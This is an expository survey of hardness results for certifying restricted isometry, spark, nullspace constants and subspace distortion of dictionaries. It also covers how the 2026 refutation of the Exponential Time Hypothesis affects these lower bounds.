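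The second step concerns the lower inequality. If some set of at most k columns of D is linearly dependent, then D maps some nonzero k-sparse vector to zero, and the lower inequality fails for every δ below 1. Now suppose spark(D) > k. Take any k columns and let G be the k × k matrix of their inner products. The smallest eigenvalue of G is the smallest factor by which these columns can multiply the squared length of a vector. The determinant of G is positive because the columns are independent, and it is an integer because the entries of G are integers, so it is at least 1. The determinant is the product of the k eigenvalues, none of which exceeds kmP², so the smallest eigenvalue is at least 1/(kmP²)ᵏ⁻¹.

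Dividing this bound by C² gives the corresponding bound for the scaled matrix. If every entry of D fits in p bits, the result is at least 2⁻⁵ᵐⁿᵖ. With δ = 1 − 2⁻⁵ᵐⁿᵖ, the scaled matrix has the (k, δ) property exactly when spark(D) > k, so one call to a fast test for restricted isometry would decide whether spark(D) > k. Writing down this δ takes polynomially many bits, so the reduction runs in polynomial time.

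The bound is loose for the columns (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Their matrix of inner products has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, and its determinant is 4. With k = m = 3 and P = 1, the argument guarantees only that the smallest eigenvalue is at least 1/81. The scaling divides the matrix with these columns by 4, which reduces the eigenvalues to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16. The restricted isometry constant δ₃ of the scaled matrix is then 15/16, which is below the proof's threshold of 1 − 1/1,296.

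For larger matrices, the threshold gets extremely close to 1. For sets of 100 columns from a matrix the size of the running example, with integer entries between −127 and 127, the determinant argument gives a δ of about 1 − 10⁻⁹⁵⁹, even without the final rounding to 2⁻⁵ᵐⁿᵖ. Standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent a positive number as small as 10⁻⁹⁵⁹. The proof therefore shows that it is hard to tell exact dependence from a near-dependence too slight for any practical computation to detect.

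Tillmann and Pfetsch acknowledge that the δ in their proof is very close to 1. Users of compressed sensing need smaller constants, such as the √2 − 1 in the sufficient condition δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 for l1 recovery. Weed (2018) reports in *Approximately Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that Cai and Zhang have since relaxed this condition to δ₂ₖ < 1/√2, about 0.71. A fast test that worked only for δ up to 0.9 would therefore be very useful, and the determinant argument doesn't rule it out.

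### Cliques and dense subgraphs

The first hardness results for restricted isometry came a year before these NP-hardness proofs and concerned much smaller constants. Koiran and Zouzias could not base them on P ≠ NP, so they assumed that certain dense subgraphs are hard to rule out. In a random graph on n vertices that contains each possible edge with probability 1/2, a large group of vertices should have about half of its possible edges. Under their assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify, for most such graphs, that every group of k vertices has a density below 1/2 + ε.

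Koiran and Zouzias connect graphs with restricted isometry by building a matrix whose columns correspond to vertices. Every column has unit length, and the inner product of two columns is +c/√n if the vertices share an edge and −c/√n if they don't, where c is a constant such as 0.3. For most random graphs such columns exist, and Cholesky decomposition finds them. The positive and negative inner products in a typical group of k columns largely cancel, so the matrix roughly preserves the length of k-sparse vectors. But in a group of k vertices with all possible edges, the inner products are all positive. Adding these columns with coefficients 1/√k gives a vector whose squared length is 1 + c(k − 1)/√n, so a good estimate of the restricted isometry constant could be used to detect such a group.

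Their two assumptions differ in the size of k and ε, and lead to different ranges of δ:

- If k = nᵃ and ε = n⁻ᵇ, with a − b < 1/2, then no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate δₖ within any constant factor. The constants in the proof tend to zero as the matrix grows. For example, with k = n^(3/4) they can shrink like n^(−1/12).
- If k is a small fixed fraction of n and ε is proportional to 1/√n, then no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish δₖ ≤ δ₀ from δₖ > κ/2, for any constant δ₀ below κ/2. Here κ is an unknown constant that forms part of the assumption.

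The second result involves constants that do not shrink, but it still does not reach the threshold √2 − 1, about 0.414. Koiran and Zouzias found an algorithm that refutes the assumption if κ exceeds √5/3, about 0.745. Hence κ/2 is at most 0.373, and both cases that are hard to distinguish can lie below the threshold.

*Hidden Cliques and the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (Koiran and Zouzias, 2012) replaces the dense-subgraph assumptions with a better-established one, that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify the absence of a clique of size n^(1/2 − ε) in most random graphs. Under this assumption, one of its theorems shows that for k = n^(1/3) it is hard to distinguish δₖ ≤ n^(−1/4) from δₖ ≥ n^(−1/6)/4. Both bounds tend to zero as n grows, and the second exceeds the first only when n is above 4¹², about 16.8 million. At the width of the running example the bounds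 are 0.09 and 0.05, so the two cases overlap and the theorem does not apply directly. Koiran and Zouzias also point out that their results do not rule out a fast algorithm that separates very small constants from those above 0.1.

These assumptions concern random graphs, but the conclusions about restricted isometry are worst-case because the matrices come from a special construction. They don't establish how hard it is to certify a matrix with random entries.

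### A large gap, from small-set expansion

Natarajan and Wu (2014), in *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property*, proved hardness for every constant δ under the small-set-expansion hypothesis. In a graph where every vertex has d edges, the expansion of a set of vertices is the number of edges leaving the set divided by d times the number of vertices in it, so it is near 0 when almost all the edges stay inside the set and near 1 when almost all of them leave. Raghavendra and Steurer's hypothesis is that it is NP-hard to distinguish a graph in which some small set has expansion near 0 from one in which every small set has expansion near 1.

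Let A be the graph's adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of vertices that share an edge. Natarajan and Wu choose D so that DᵀD = I − A/d. If z has a 1 for every vertex in a set and zeros elsewhere, then applying D to z multiplies its squared length by the set's expansion. A small set with low expansion so gives a sparse vector that D shrinks to a small fraction of its length.

The other direction is harder because the proof has to turn a sparse vector with arbitrary real entries into a set of vertices. Suppose that D multiplies the squared length of some sparse vector by λ. Natarajan and Wu first make the entries non-negative, which cannot increase the factor, and scale the largest to 1. They then pick a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and keep the vertices whose entries are at least t, choosing the distribution of t so that a vertex with entry zᵢ is kept with probability zᵢ². A calculation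 with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that some threshold gives a set with expansion at most √(λ(2 − λ)), and this set has no more vertices than the vector has nonzero entries.

This is a sparse version of Cheeger's inequality, a standard result linking the eigenvalues of a graph to its expansion. The standard bound, √(2λ), is too weak here because at λ = 1/2 it already equals 1, the largest expansion possible. The sparse bound, √(λ(2 − λ)), gives 0.87 at that point and stays below 1 whenever λ does. So if every small set has expansion near 1, D can't shrink any sparse vector by much.

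The resulting theorem is that for every constant δ between 0 and 1 and every constant R ≥ 1, there is a sparsity k for which it is hard to distinguish a matrix with the (k, δ) property from one that lacks even the (k/R, 1 − δ) property. With δ = 0.01 and R = 100, for example, it is hard to distinguish a matrix that almost preserves the length of every k-sparse vector from one that shrinks some (k/100)-sparse vector almost to zero. Natarajan and Wu define δ by length instead of squared length, which changes the numbers slightly but not the range.

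They also mistakenly describe the earlier NP-hardness proofs as covering only values of δ that tend to zero, when in those proofs 1 − δ tends to zero. Their criticism that these values are impractical still holds. But their own theorem depends on a hypothesis they call uncertain, and they left proving NP-hardness without it as an open problem.

### NP-hardness for every constant

Weed solved this problem by proving that, for every δ between 0 and 1, there are constants λ₁ and λ₂ greater than 1 for which it is NP-hard to distinguish a matrix with the (k, δ) property from one without the (k/λ₁, λ₂δ) property. An algorithm may give any answer on matrices that fit neither case. The task remains NP-hard even when the matrix is known to satisfy the upper inequality, so the hardness comes from checking the lower inequality, which is the one that matters for uniqueness.

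The reduction starts from a version of satisfiability in which each clause has at most three variables and is satisfied when exactly one of them is true, and each variable appears in at most six clauses. The PCP theorem implies that, for some constant α, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from formulas in which every assignment violates more than a fraction α of the clauses.

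For a formula with N variables, Weed's matrix has 3N columns. Each variable has a "true" column and a "false" column, and there are N reference columns. A code z then consists of three lists of N coefficients, and the squared length of Dz is a sum of four parts:

- the squares of all the "true" and "false" coefficients;
- a large penalty if the reference coefficients differ from one another;
- a large penalty if a variable's "true" and "false" coefficients do not add up to its reference coefficient;
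- a small penalty for each clause whose "true" coefficients do not add up to a reference coefficient.

An assignment of truth values corresponds to a code with 2N ones, so the code has squared length 2N. All the reference coefficients are 1, and each variable has a 1 in either its "true" or its "false" column. The first part of the sum contributes N and the large penalties vanish, so if the assignment satisfies every clause, D multiplies the squared length by exactly 1/2.

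Sparsity keeps other codes close to assignments. Splitting a variable's 1 into two halves would reduce the first part of the sum, since the squares of the halves add up to only 1/2, but it requires an extra nonzero entry. Weed shows that any code with about 2N nonzero entries that D shrinks as much as possible must be close to an assignment for most variables. If every assignment violates many clauses, the penalties for those clauses add up, and D multiplies the squared length of every code with about 2N nonzero entries by at least (1 + c)/2 for some constant c > 0.

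This proves the theorem for one value of δ. To reach smaller values, Weed appends a multiple of the identity matrix below a scaled copy of D, which brings all the factors closer to 1. For larger values, multiplying D by a constant below 1 is enough. The original matrix has more rows than columns, but a QR factorisation gives a square matrix with nearly the same effect on lengths. Weed then uses a device of Koiran and Zouzias, placing that matrix in a block beside a known matrix with good restricted isometry, to get as many columns per row as required. The theorem therefore covers matrices with seven atoms per dimension, the ratio in the running example.

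The gap between good matrices and those "far" from good is very small. In Weed's main construction, λ₁ is less than 1 + 10⁻¹⁰, so for any k below ten billion, k/λ₁ is less than one atom short of k. The constant λ₂ is even closer to 1. Weed did not try to optimise them but expects that even a more careful proof would leave both very close to 1. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can determine restricted isometry constants almost exactly, but ruling out a fast algorithm for rough estimates still requires a further assumption, such as the small-set-expansion hypothesis or those of Koiran and Zouzias about cliques and dense subgraphs.

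Weed's theorem also does not depend on the hardness of spark. In the main construction, Dz = 0 only when z = 0, so the columns are linearly independent and every representation is unique. The hard part is measuring how close the columns come to dependence, so an algorithm that computed spark would not by itself solve these instances.

### The nullspace constant

Tillmann and Pfetsch use a shorter argument to prove that computing the nullspace constant αₖ is NP-hard. If some nonzero nullspace vector has at most k nonzero entries, those entries hold its entire absolute sum, so αₖ = 1. Otherwise, any k entries of a nonzero nullspace vector hold less than its entire absolute sum. Some nullspace vector attains the largest possible share, so αₖ < 1. Hence αₖ < 1 exactly when spark(D) > k, and anyone who could compute αₖ could decide whether spark(D) > k.

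This proof has the same weakness as the determinant argument. It shows that αₖ is hard to distinguish from 1, but l1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code if and only if αₖ is below 1/2. Tillmann and Pfetsch left open whether deciding αₖ < 1/2 is also NP-hard. *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered by 1-Norm Minimization?* (Kaba, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes certifying l1 recovery as NP-hard for general matrices, but Tillmann and Pfetsch's theorem covers only computing the constant.

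Kaba and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for the signed incidence matrices of graphs. They show that, for any matrix, the search for αₖ can be limited to nullspace vectors whose nonzero entries lie on a single circuit. A general matrix can have exponentially many circuits, each with a different pattern of large and small entries. In a signed incidence matrix, the circuits are the cycles of the graph, and the nonzero entries of each cycle's nullspace vector all have the same absolute value. Any k entries on a cycle of length g therefore make up k/g of the vector's l1 norm, and the shortest cycle gives the largest share. If the shortest cycle has length 7, then α₃ = 3/7 and l1 minimisation recovers every 3-sparse code, but α₄ = 4/7 and it fails for some 4-sparse code. For these matrices, l1 minimisation recovers all k-sparse codes exactly when spark(D) > 2k, which is also the condition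 for uniqueness.

### The upper constant and sparse principal component analysis

The upper inequality has a separate hardness proof. Finding the largest factor by which D can multiply the squared length of a k-sparse vector is the same problem as sparse principal component analysis, which is the search for the combination of at most k variables along which the data vary most. Tillmann and Pfetsch prove by a reduction from the clique problem that this problem is strongly NP-hard, so it stays hard even when the numbers in the input are small.

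Their reduction uses the fact that the adjacency matrix of a k-clique has largest eigenvalue k − 1, while every other graph on k vertices has a smaller one. For example, the largest eigenvalue is 2 for a triangle and √2 for a triangle with one edge missing. Suppose D has one column of squared length n² for each of the n vertices of a graph, and two columns have inner product 1 if their vertices share an edge and 0 otherwise. Then the largest factor by which D multiplies the squared length of a k-sparse vector is n² + k − 1 if the graph has a k-clique, and smaller if it doesn't.

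Such a matrix needs only zeros and ones. D has one row for each edge, with a 1 in the columns of its two end vertices, and enough extra rows with a single 1 to bring every column to n² ones. The hardness therefore can't come from large integers, whereas it might in the reduction from clique to spark. This makes the result more relevant to SAE decoders.

The upper constant, however, has no bearing on uniqueness. It becomes large when many atoms point in similar directions, even if they are linearly independent. For instance, a hundred linearly independent unit atoms with pairwise cosines of 0.1 can multiply a squared length by 10.9. The best evidence that large numbers are unnecessary for the lower inequality is Weed's main construction, whose entries also need only a few digits.

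### Short proofs that a constant is too large

Tillmann and Pfetsch left open whether the problem of certifying restricted isometry for a given δ belongs to coNP. Naming k atoms that violate the (k, δ) property should make it easy to refute a false claim that D has it, but the difficulty is numerical precision. Koiran and Zouzias observe that linear algebra can be used to compute the constant efficiently for a single set of columns. However, eigenvalues are usually irrational, so a numerical calculation might not settle whether an extremely close case falls above or below the threshold.

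When the entries of D and the value of δ are rational, we can test k atoms exactly without computing any eigenvalues. Let G be the matrix of inner products of the k atoms. Its eigenvalues all lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ exactly when neither G − (1 − δ)I nor (1 + δ)I − G has a negative eigenvalue, which Gaussian elimination in exact fractions can check in polynomial time. A list of k atoms that fails this test certifies that the bound does not hold, so the problem is in coNP. The reduction from spark also makes it coNP-hard, so it is coNP-complete.

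## Hardness of approximation and the assumptions behind it

An approximation of the spark can be enough to guarantee that codes are unique. Suppose an algorithm returns a number between the spark and γ times the spark. For a full-spark dictionary with the dimensions of the running example, that number would be at least 2,305, which proves that the spark is at least 2,305/γ. With γ = 23, this bound is just above 100, enough to guarantee that every 50-sparse code is unique. The clique reduction doesn't rule out such an algorithm, because a clique may change the spark of its matrix by only one.

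The best known approximation algorithm, which Berman and Karpinski published in 2001, has a factor of O(n/log n). With a hidden constant of 1 and a base-2 logarithm, the factor is about 1,170 for the running example, and the algorithm would prove only that the spark is at least 2, meaning that no atom is zero.

### No constant factor

Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inapproximability of Finding Sparse Vectors in Codes, Subspaces, and Lattices* that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the sparsest nonzero vector of a real subspace within any constant factor, unless NP ⊆ BPP. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Every subspace is the nullspace of some matrix, and the spark of that matrix is the number of nonzero entries in the subspace's sparsest nonzero vector. The same result therefore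 applies to approximating spark for dictionaries in general. Previously, only exact computation was known to be hard over the real numbers.

Stronger assumptions give larger factors:

- If randomised algorithms can't solve every NP problem in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2 to the power of a fixed power of log n, then no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0.
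- If some NP problem has no randomised algorithm running in time 2^(n^δ) for some δ > 0, then for some constant c > 0 no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of n^(c/log log n).

Both factors grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, so a wide gap remains between them and the factor of Berman and Karpinski's algorithm. For example, an algorithm with a factor of √n would contradict none of these results. In the running example, √n is 128, and such an algorithm could prove that a full-spark dictionary has a spark of at least 19, which would guarantee unique codes up to k = 9.

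### From quadratic equations to sparse vectors

Weed's theorem on restricted isometry relies on the PCP theorem, as most hardness-of-approximation results do. Bhattiprolu and colleagues avoid it by starting from systems of quadratic equations, which can describe any Boolean circuit. The equation x(x − 1) = 0 forces a variable to be 0 or 1, and x₃² = x₁x₂ makes x₃ the output of an AND gate with inputs x₁ and x₂. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish systems with a solution in zeros and ones from systems with no real solution.

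The next step makes the equations linear by replacing each product xᵢxⱼ with the entry X[i, j] of a symmetric matrix X. Each solution x of the original system gives a rank-1 solution xxᵀ of the linear system. But the linear system can have solutions of higher rank that don't correspond to any x. For example, the equations x₁² = 1, x₂² = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0 have no solution, but the 2 × 2 identity matrix satisfies their linear version.

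Bhattiprolu and colleagues use sparsity to separate rank-1 matrices from those of higher rank. They encode x as a longer vector y in a carefully chosen subspace C, and they replace X with a larger symmetric matrix Y whose rows and columns all lie in C. Let w be the smallest number of nonzero entries in any nonzero vector of C. If y has about w nonzero entries, then Y = yyᵀ has about w². If Y has rank 2 or more, it has two linearly independent columns. Suppose any two linearly independent vectors in C together occupy almost 2w positions. Then Y has almost 2w nonzero rows, each with at least w nonzero entries, for a total of almost 2w². The sparsest solution therefore has nearly twice as many nonzero entries when the quadratic system has no solution.

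Over the real numbers, most of the difficulty is in finding a suitable C, because sparse vectors in a subspace can have nonzero entries in almost all the same positions. In the plane spanned by (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 4), every nonzero vector has at least three nonzero entries, but the nonzero entries of any two vectors together occupy at most four positions. With vectors of length 100 built the same way, the minimum is 99 nonzero entries and any two vectors together occupy at most 100 positions.

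The sparse vectors in the nullspace of a random matrix R of +1s and −1s overlap much less. Multiplying a row of R by a vector with w ones and zeros elsewhere gives zero if w random signs cancel, which has a probability of about 1/√w. The probability that all h rows give zero is about (1/√w)ʰ. The number of such vectors also grows with w, so at a certain w the expected number of them in the nullspace jumps from nearly zero to an enormous number. Two vectors whose ones share no positions are both in the nullspace with a probability of only about (1/w)ʰ, the square of the probability for one vector, so such pairs first appear when the two vectors together occupy about 2w positions.

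To extend this to vectors with arbitrary real entries, Bhattiprolu and colleagues first use the restricted isometry property of random sign matrices to exclude nullspace vectors concentrated on a few entries. For the remaining vectors, they then use a theorem of Rudelson and Vershynin that bounds the probability that randomly signed sums come close to zero. A Gaussian matrix would not work here, because with probability 1 its nullspace contains no nonzero vector made of zeros and ones.

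A second random matrix T recovers x from y. The nullspace contains so many vectors with about w ones that, with high probability, every possible x equals Ty for some such vector y. The system also needs an extra coordinate for the constants in the quadratic equations, so that its solutions form a subspace.

The final step, tensoring, increases the gap from nearly 2 to any constant. For a subspace V whose sparsest nonzero vector has s nonzero entries, take all matrices whose rows and columns lie in V. The sparsest nonzero matrix among them has exactly s² nonzero entries. Any nonzero column has at least s nonzero entries, so the matrix has at least s nonzero rows, each with at least s nonzero entries. The matrix vvᵀ, where v is a sparsest nonzero vector of V, achieves this minimum. A gap of 1.9 becomes 3.6 after squaring and 24.8 in a fivefold product, which is enough to rule out the factor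 of 23.

The matrix stays polynomial in size for any fixed number of products. A gap that grows with n requires a growing number of products, which makes the matrix larger than any polynomial in n. A fast approximation algorithm would still solve every NP problem, but only in the longer times named in the two stronger assumptions.

### Small integers and non-negative codes

The clique reduction left open whether spark is easy to compute when the entries are small integers. The new reduction produces matrices whose integer entries are bounded by a polynomial in the matrix size, and tensoring only repeats these entries. Spark is therefore hard to compute even when the entries are small, at least under randomised reductions.

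The clique reduction also didn't cover non-negative codes, such as those of SAEs. Bhattiprolu and colleagues prove that their problem stays hard when the sparse vector, if there is one, contains only zeros and ones, which implies that uniqueness is hard to decide for non-negative codes too. With a gap of 3, the problem is to distinguish two cases. In the first, some nonzero nullspace vector v has at most s ones and zeros elsewhere. Any atom that v uses then has two non-negative s-sparse codes, one with a single 1 for that atom and another that adds v to it. In the second, the spark is at least 3s, so every s-sparse code is unique, whatever its signs. A fast test for uniqueness among non-negative s-sparse codes would distinguish these cases and so imply that NP ⊆ BPP.

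### Approximating the sparsest code of a signal

Approximating the sparsest solution of Dz = x is at least as hard as approximating the spark, so the same factors apply. Suppose a fast algorithm always found a code with at most γ times as many nonzero entries as the sparsest. Using it in place of an exact solver in the earlier atom-by-atom computation would then approximate the spark σ to within a factor of γ. The result is at least σ because it is the size of a dependent set of atoms. It is at most γ(σ − 1) + 1 ≤ γσ because some atom has a code with σ − 1 nonzero entries in terms of the others.

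Bhattiprolu and colleagues note that hardness of approximation for the analogous problem in codes over finite fields follows quite easily from the PCP theorem, and that Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk showed this in 1993. Hardness for the versions with x = 0 took much longer to prove. PCP reductions usually replace each variable and constraint with a small gadget, and over the real numbers these gadgets tend to create very sparse solutions that correspond to nothing in the original problem.

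A direct reduction also works. It fixes the extra coordinate at 1, which turns the equations Dz = 0 into equations of the form Dz = x, and the sparse solution still consists of zeros and ones. The problem therefore remains hard for non-negative codes. Unless NP ⊆ BPP, no polynomial-time encoder is guaranteed to find an exact code within a constant factor of the sparsest for every dictionary and every signal that has an exact code.

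### Subspace distortion

Like spark, these results depend only on which entries are nonzero, so an entry of 10⁻⁶ counts the same as an entry of 1. *Inapproximability of ℓ1 → ℓ2 Subspace Distortion* (Bhattiprolu, 2026) studies a measure that tolerates noise. The distortion of a vector with n entries is √n times its Euclidean length, divided by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It is 1 when all entries have the same absolute value and √n when only one entry is nonzero. The distortion Δ of a subspace is the largest distortion of any nonzero vector in it.

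In the running example, a nullspace vector could have two entries of size 1 and 2,303 entries of size 10⁻⁶. Its 2,305 nonzero entries are consistent with full spark, but its distortion is about 90, close to the 90.5 of a vector with only two nonzero entries of equal size. The distortion therefore makes it obvious that two atoms are nearly dependent, which spark does not reflect.

An upper bound on the distortion Δ of the nullspace would give both kinds of guarantee. A vector with s nonzero entries has a distortion of at least √(n/s), so the spark is at least n/Δ². The absolute values of any k entries of a vector sum to at most √k times its Euclidean length, so the nullspace constant αₖ is at most Δ√(k/n). In the running example, a distortion of 9 or less would show that l1 minimisation recovers every 50-sparse code. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

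Bhattiprolu proves that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the distortion within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve every NP problem in quasi-polynomial time. Previously, NP-hardness was known only for factors that tend to 1 as n grows. Hardness for a factor as large as Bhattiprolu's was known only under the small-set-expansion hypothesis, which Natarajan and Wu used for restricted isometry. The factors of the best approximation algorithms grow like a fixed power of n, so a useful estimate that works for every matrix is unlikely.

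The proof starts from a theorem of Briët, Regev and Saket that it is NP-hard to decide whether a subspace contains a vector with all entries equal to ±1/√n or is far from all such vectors. These are the least sparse vectors, while maximising distortion favours sparse ones, so Bhattiprolu constructs a random map that reverses the order. The construction samples entries of a vector x at random and scales the length of each sample so that it is always 1 when the entries of x are all ±1/√n. It then averages the larger of 1 and this scaled length over the samples. If a few entries of x are unusually large, some samples will contain them and have scaled lengths well above 1. The samples that miss them can't bring the average back down, because each still counts as 1.

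No single sample size works for all vectors, because small samples rarely include a lone large entry, and in large samples many moderately large entries average out. Bhattiprolu therefore uses sample sizes that increase geometrically up to about n. The resulting gap is only 1 plus an inverse power of log n, and must be amplified to reach the final factor.

### Finding a small dependent set

The results so far concern polynomial time, but for fixed k even checking every set of 2k atoms takes polynomial time, roughly n²ᵏ steps. A much better algorithm would run in time f(k)·nᶜ, where f is any computable function and the exponent c doesn't depend on k. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), and parameterised complexity is the study of which problems have them. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, gives the example of vertex cover,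 the problem of choosing k vertices of a graph that touch every edge. At least one end of each edge must be chosen, so an algorithm can take an uncovered edge, try each end, and repeat until it has chosen k vertices. This takes about 2ᵏ steps times a polynomial in the size of the graph.

No fixed-parameter algorithm is known for finding a clique of q vertices, with q as the parameter. Problems at least as hard as clique under parameterized reductions are called W[1]-hard. The hypothesis FPT ≠ W[1], the parameterized analogue of P ≠ NP, implies that none of them is fixed-parameter tractable.

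The clique reduction turns a question about q-cliques into one about dependent sets of q(q − 1)/2 columns, a number that does not depend on the size of the graph. An algorithm that finds k dependent columns in time f(k)·nᶜ would therefore make clique fixed-parameter tractable, so finding k dependent columns is W[1]-hard. Finding a code with at most k nonzero entries is also W[1]-hard, because one such search per atom would find the smallest dependent set.

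There are also hardness results for matrices over finite fields. *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015) shows that finding the sparsest solution in arithmetic modulo 2 is W[1]-hard even with only O(k log n) rows. *Fixed-parameter Approximability of Boolean MinCSPs* (2016) shows that, when the field size may grow polynomially with the input, no fixed-parameter algorithm can distinguish matrices with k dependent columns from those with no dependent set of k log k columns unless FPT = W[1]. The clique reduction gives no such gap for real matrices.

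These theorems don't determine how the exponent of n must grow with k. Researchers used to answer such questions with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause contains at most three variables or their negations. With n variables, trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps.

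OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Its algorithm runs in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor, so for every c > 0 the exponent is below cn once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. A Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies formalised their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

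The improvement appears extremely slowly. If we ignore the hidden constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97n. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version in the main text searches exhaustively when there are fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The faster version in the appendix does so below 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The algorithm therefore tries every assignment on any input that a computer could hold. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will beat the solvers people already use.

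The new algorithm also gives no evident theoretical speed-up for spark. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that a problem benefits if it can be translated into 3-SAT without too many extra variables, as vertex cover can. A translation that needs n log n variables is too large, because the exponent then exceeds n. For spark, n variables can record which columns are chosen, but checking that those columns are dependent requires arithmetic on m-dimensional vectors, and encoding this arithmetic directly takes far more variables. Subset Sum, the starting point of Khachiyan's proof, has the same difficulty. The best algorithm for it still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

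### Which lower bounds lost their premise

ETH implied that no algorithm finds a q-clique among v vertices in time f(q)·v^o(q). In the clique reduction q is roughly √(2k), which gave a lower bound of n^Ω(√k) for finding k dependent columns. ETH also implied that clique takes time 2^Ω(√e) on graphs with e edges. The reduction creates one column per edge, so computing the spark of an n-column matrix had to take time 2^Ω(√n). Both arguments rely on ETH, which is now known to be false, although their conclusions may still be true.

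Slightly weaker assumptions recover much of the lost hardness. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt introduced in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the statement that 3-SAT has no algorithm running in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this because their exponent, n log log n/√log n, eventually exceeds every power of n below 1. Their framework, applied to the clique reduction, rules out computing the spark in time 2^(n^(1/2−ε)), which is almost the old bound.

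The bound for k dependent columns needs a different replacement. Szeider has proposed the k × k Clique Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm running in time 2^o(k log k) can decide whether a graph whose vertices form a k × k grid has a clique with one vertex from each row. As Molter explains, this hypothesis restores the old bound for clique, and the bound for dependent columns follows as before.

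Refuting ETH does not refute FPT ≠ W[1], the assumption behind W[1]-hardness results, because ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1] but nobody has proved the converse. *Parameterized Intractability of Even Set and Shortest Vector Problem from Gap-ETH* (2018) proves that finding the smallest dependent set modulo 2 is not fixed-parameter tractable, assuming Gap-ETH, a stronger form of ETH that the new algorithms also refute. The theorem also holds under the Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis, a weaker assumption that a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself contradict.

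The new algorithms do not undermine the approximation theorems either. Even the strongest of the theorems' assumptions fails only if randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in time 2^(n^δ) for every δ > 0, including δ = 0.01. The new exponent for 3-SAT is much larger than this.

| Task | Running time ruled out | Premise | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the spark | polynomial | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
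| Approximate the spark within a constant factor | polynomial | NP ⊄ BPP | unaffected |
| Approximate the distortion within 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) | polynomial | no randomised quasi-polynomial algorithms for all of NP | unaffected |
| Find k dependent columns | f(k)·nᶜ | FPT ≠ W[1] | unaffected |
| Find k dependent columns | f(k)·n^o(√k) | ETH | premise false, but the k × k Clique Hypothesis gives the same bound |
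| Compute the spark | 2^o(√n) | ETH | premise false, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |

Like ETH, the 3SUM conjecture has failed. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and many researchers had believed that the exponent in its running time could not be lower than 2. Bill Gasarch's post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, lists an O(n^1.9992) algorithm by Anthropic. By the determinant identity behind Khachiyan's proof, three distinct numbers add up to zero exactly when their columns of the form (1, t, t³) are linearly dependent. The conjecture therefore implied that finding three dependent columns in a matrix with three rows and n columns takes about n² steps, but this argument no longer holds. The practical effect is negligible, since for n = 16,384 the lower exponent reduces the number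 of steps by less than 1%, ignoring constant factors.

Gasarch also notes that the unique games conjecture has been proved. The small-set-expansion hypothesis implies this conjecture, but the converse is not known, so Natarajan and Wu's theorem on restricted isometry still depends on an unproved assumption.

### The status of P versus NP

Whether P equals NP is still open. In a Computational Complexity post of 3 December 2026, Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published the next day, discusses the announced solutions of the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems but reports none for P versus NP.

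Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof, by a person or a machine, because there are no good approaches to showing that every efficient algorithm fails. Predictions of this kind have become less reliable. In a draft from about two years earlier, Gasarch still described ETH as widely believed, largely because many people had failed to find a faster algorithm. The same evidence supports P ≠ NP, but Gasarch is more convinced by the fact that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. A slightly subexponential algorithm would not have such broad consequences.

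Every premise in the table, including the replacements for ETH, would fail if P = NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing spark would then exist, but it could still be too slow to use, as Fortnow points out for NP problems in general.

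## Evidence about random dictionaries

Worst-case hardness does not rule out a fast method that works on most dictionaries, and random matrices are the natural place to look for one. Suppose the entries of D are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/m. With high probability, D has the (s, δ) restricted isometry property for every s up to about δ²m/log n. Here s is the number of atoms considered together, so uniqueness of k-sparse codes corresponds to s = 2k. For a fixed δ, this bound on s grows like m/log n, but nobody knows a fast method that proves the property for a given draw when s is much larger than √m.

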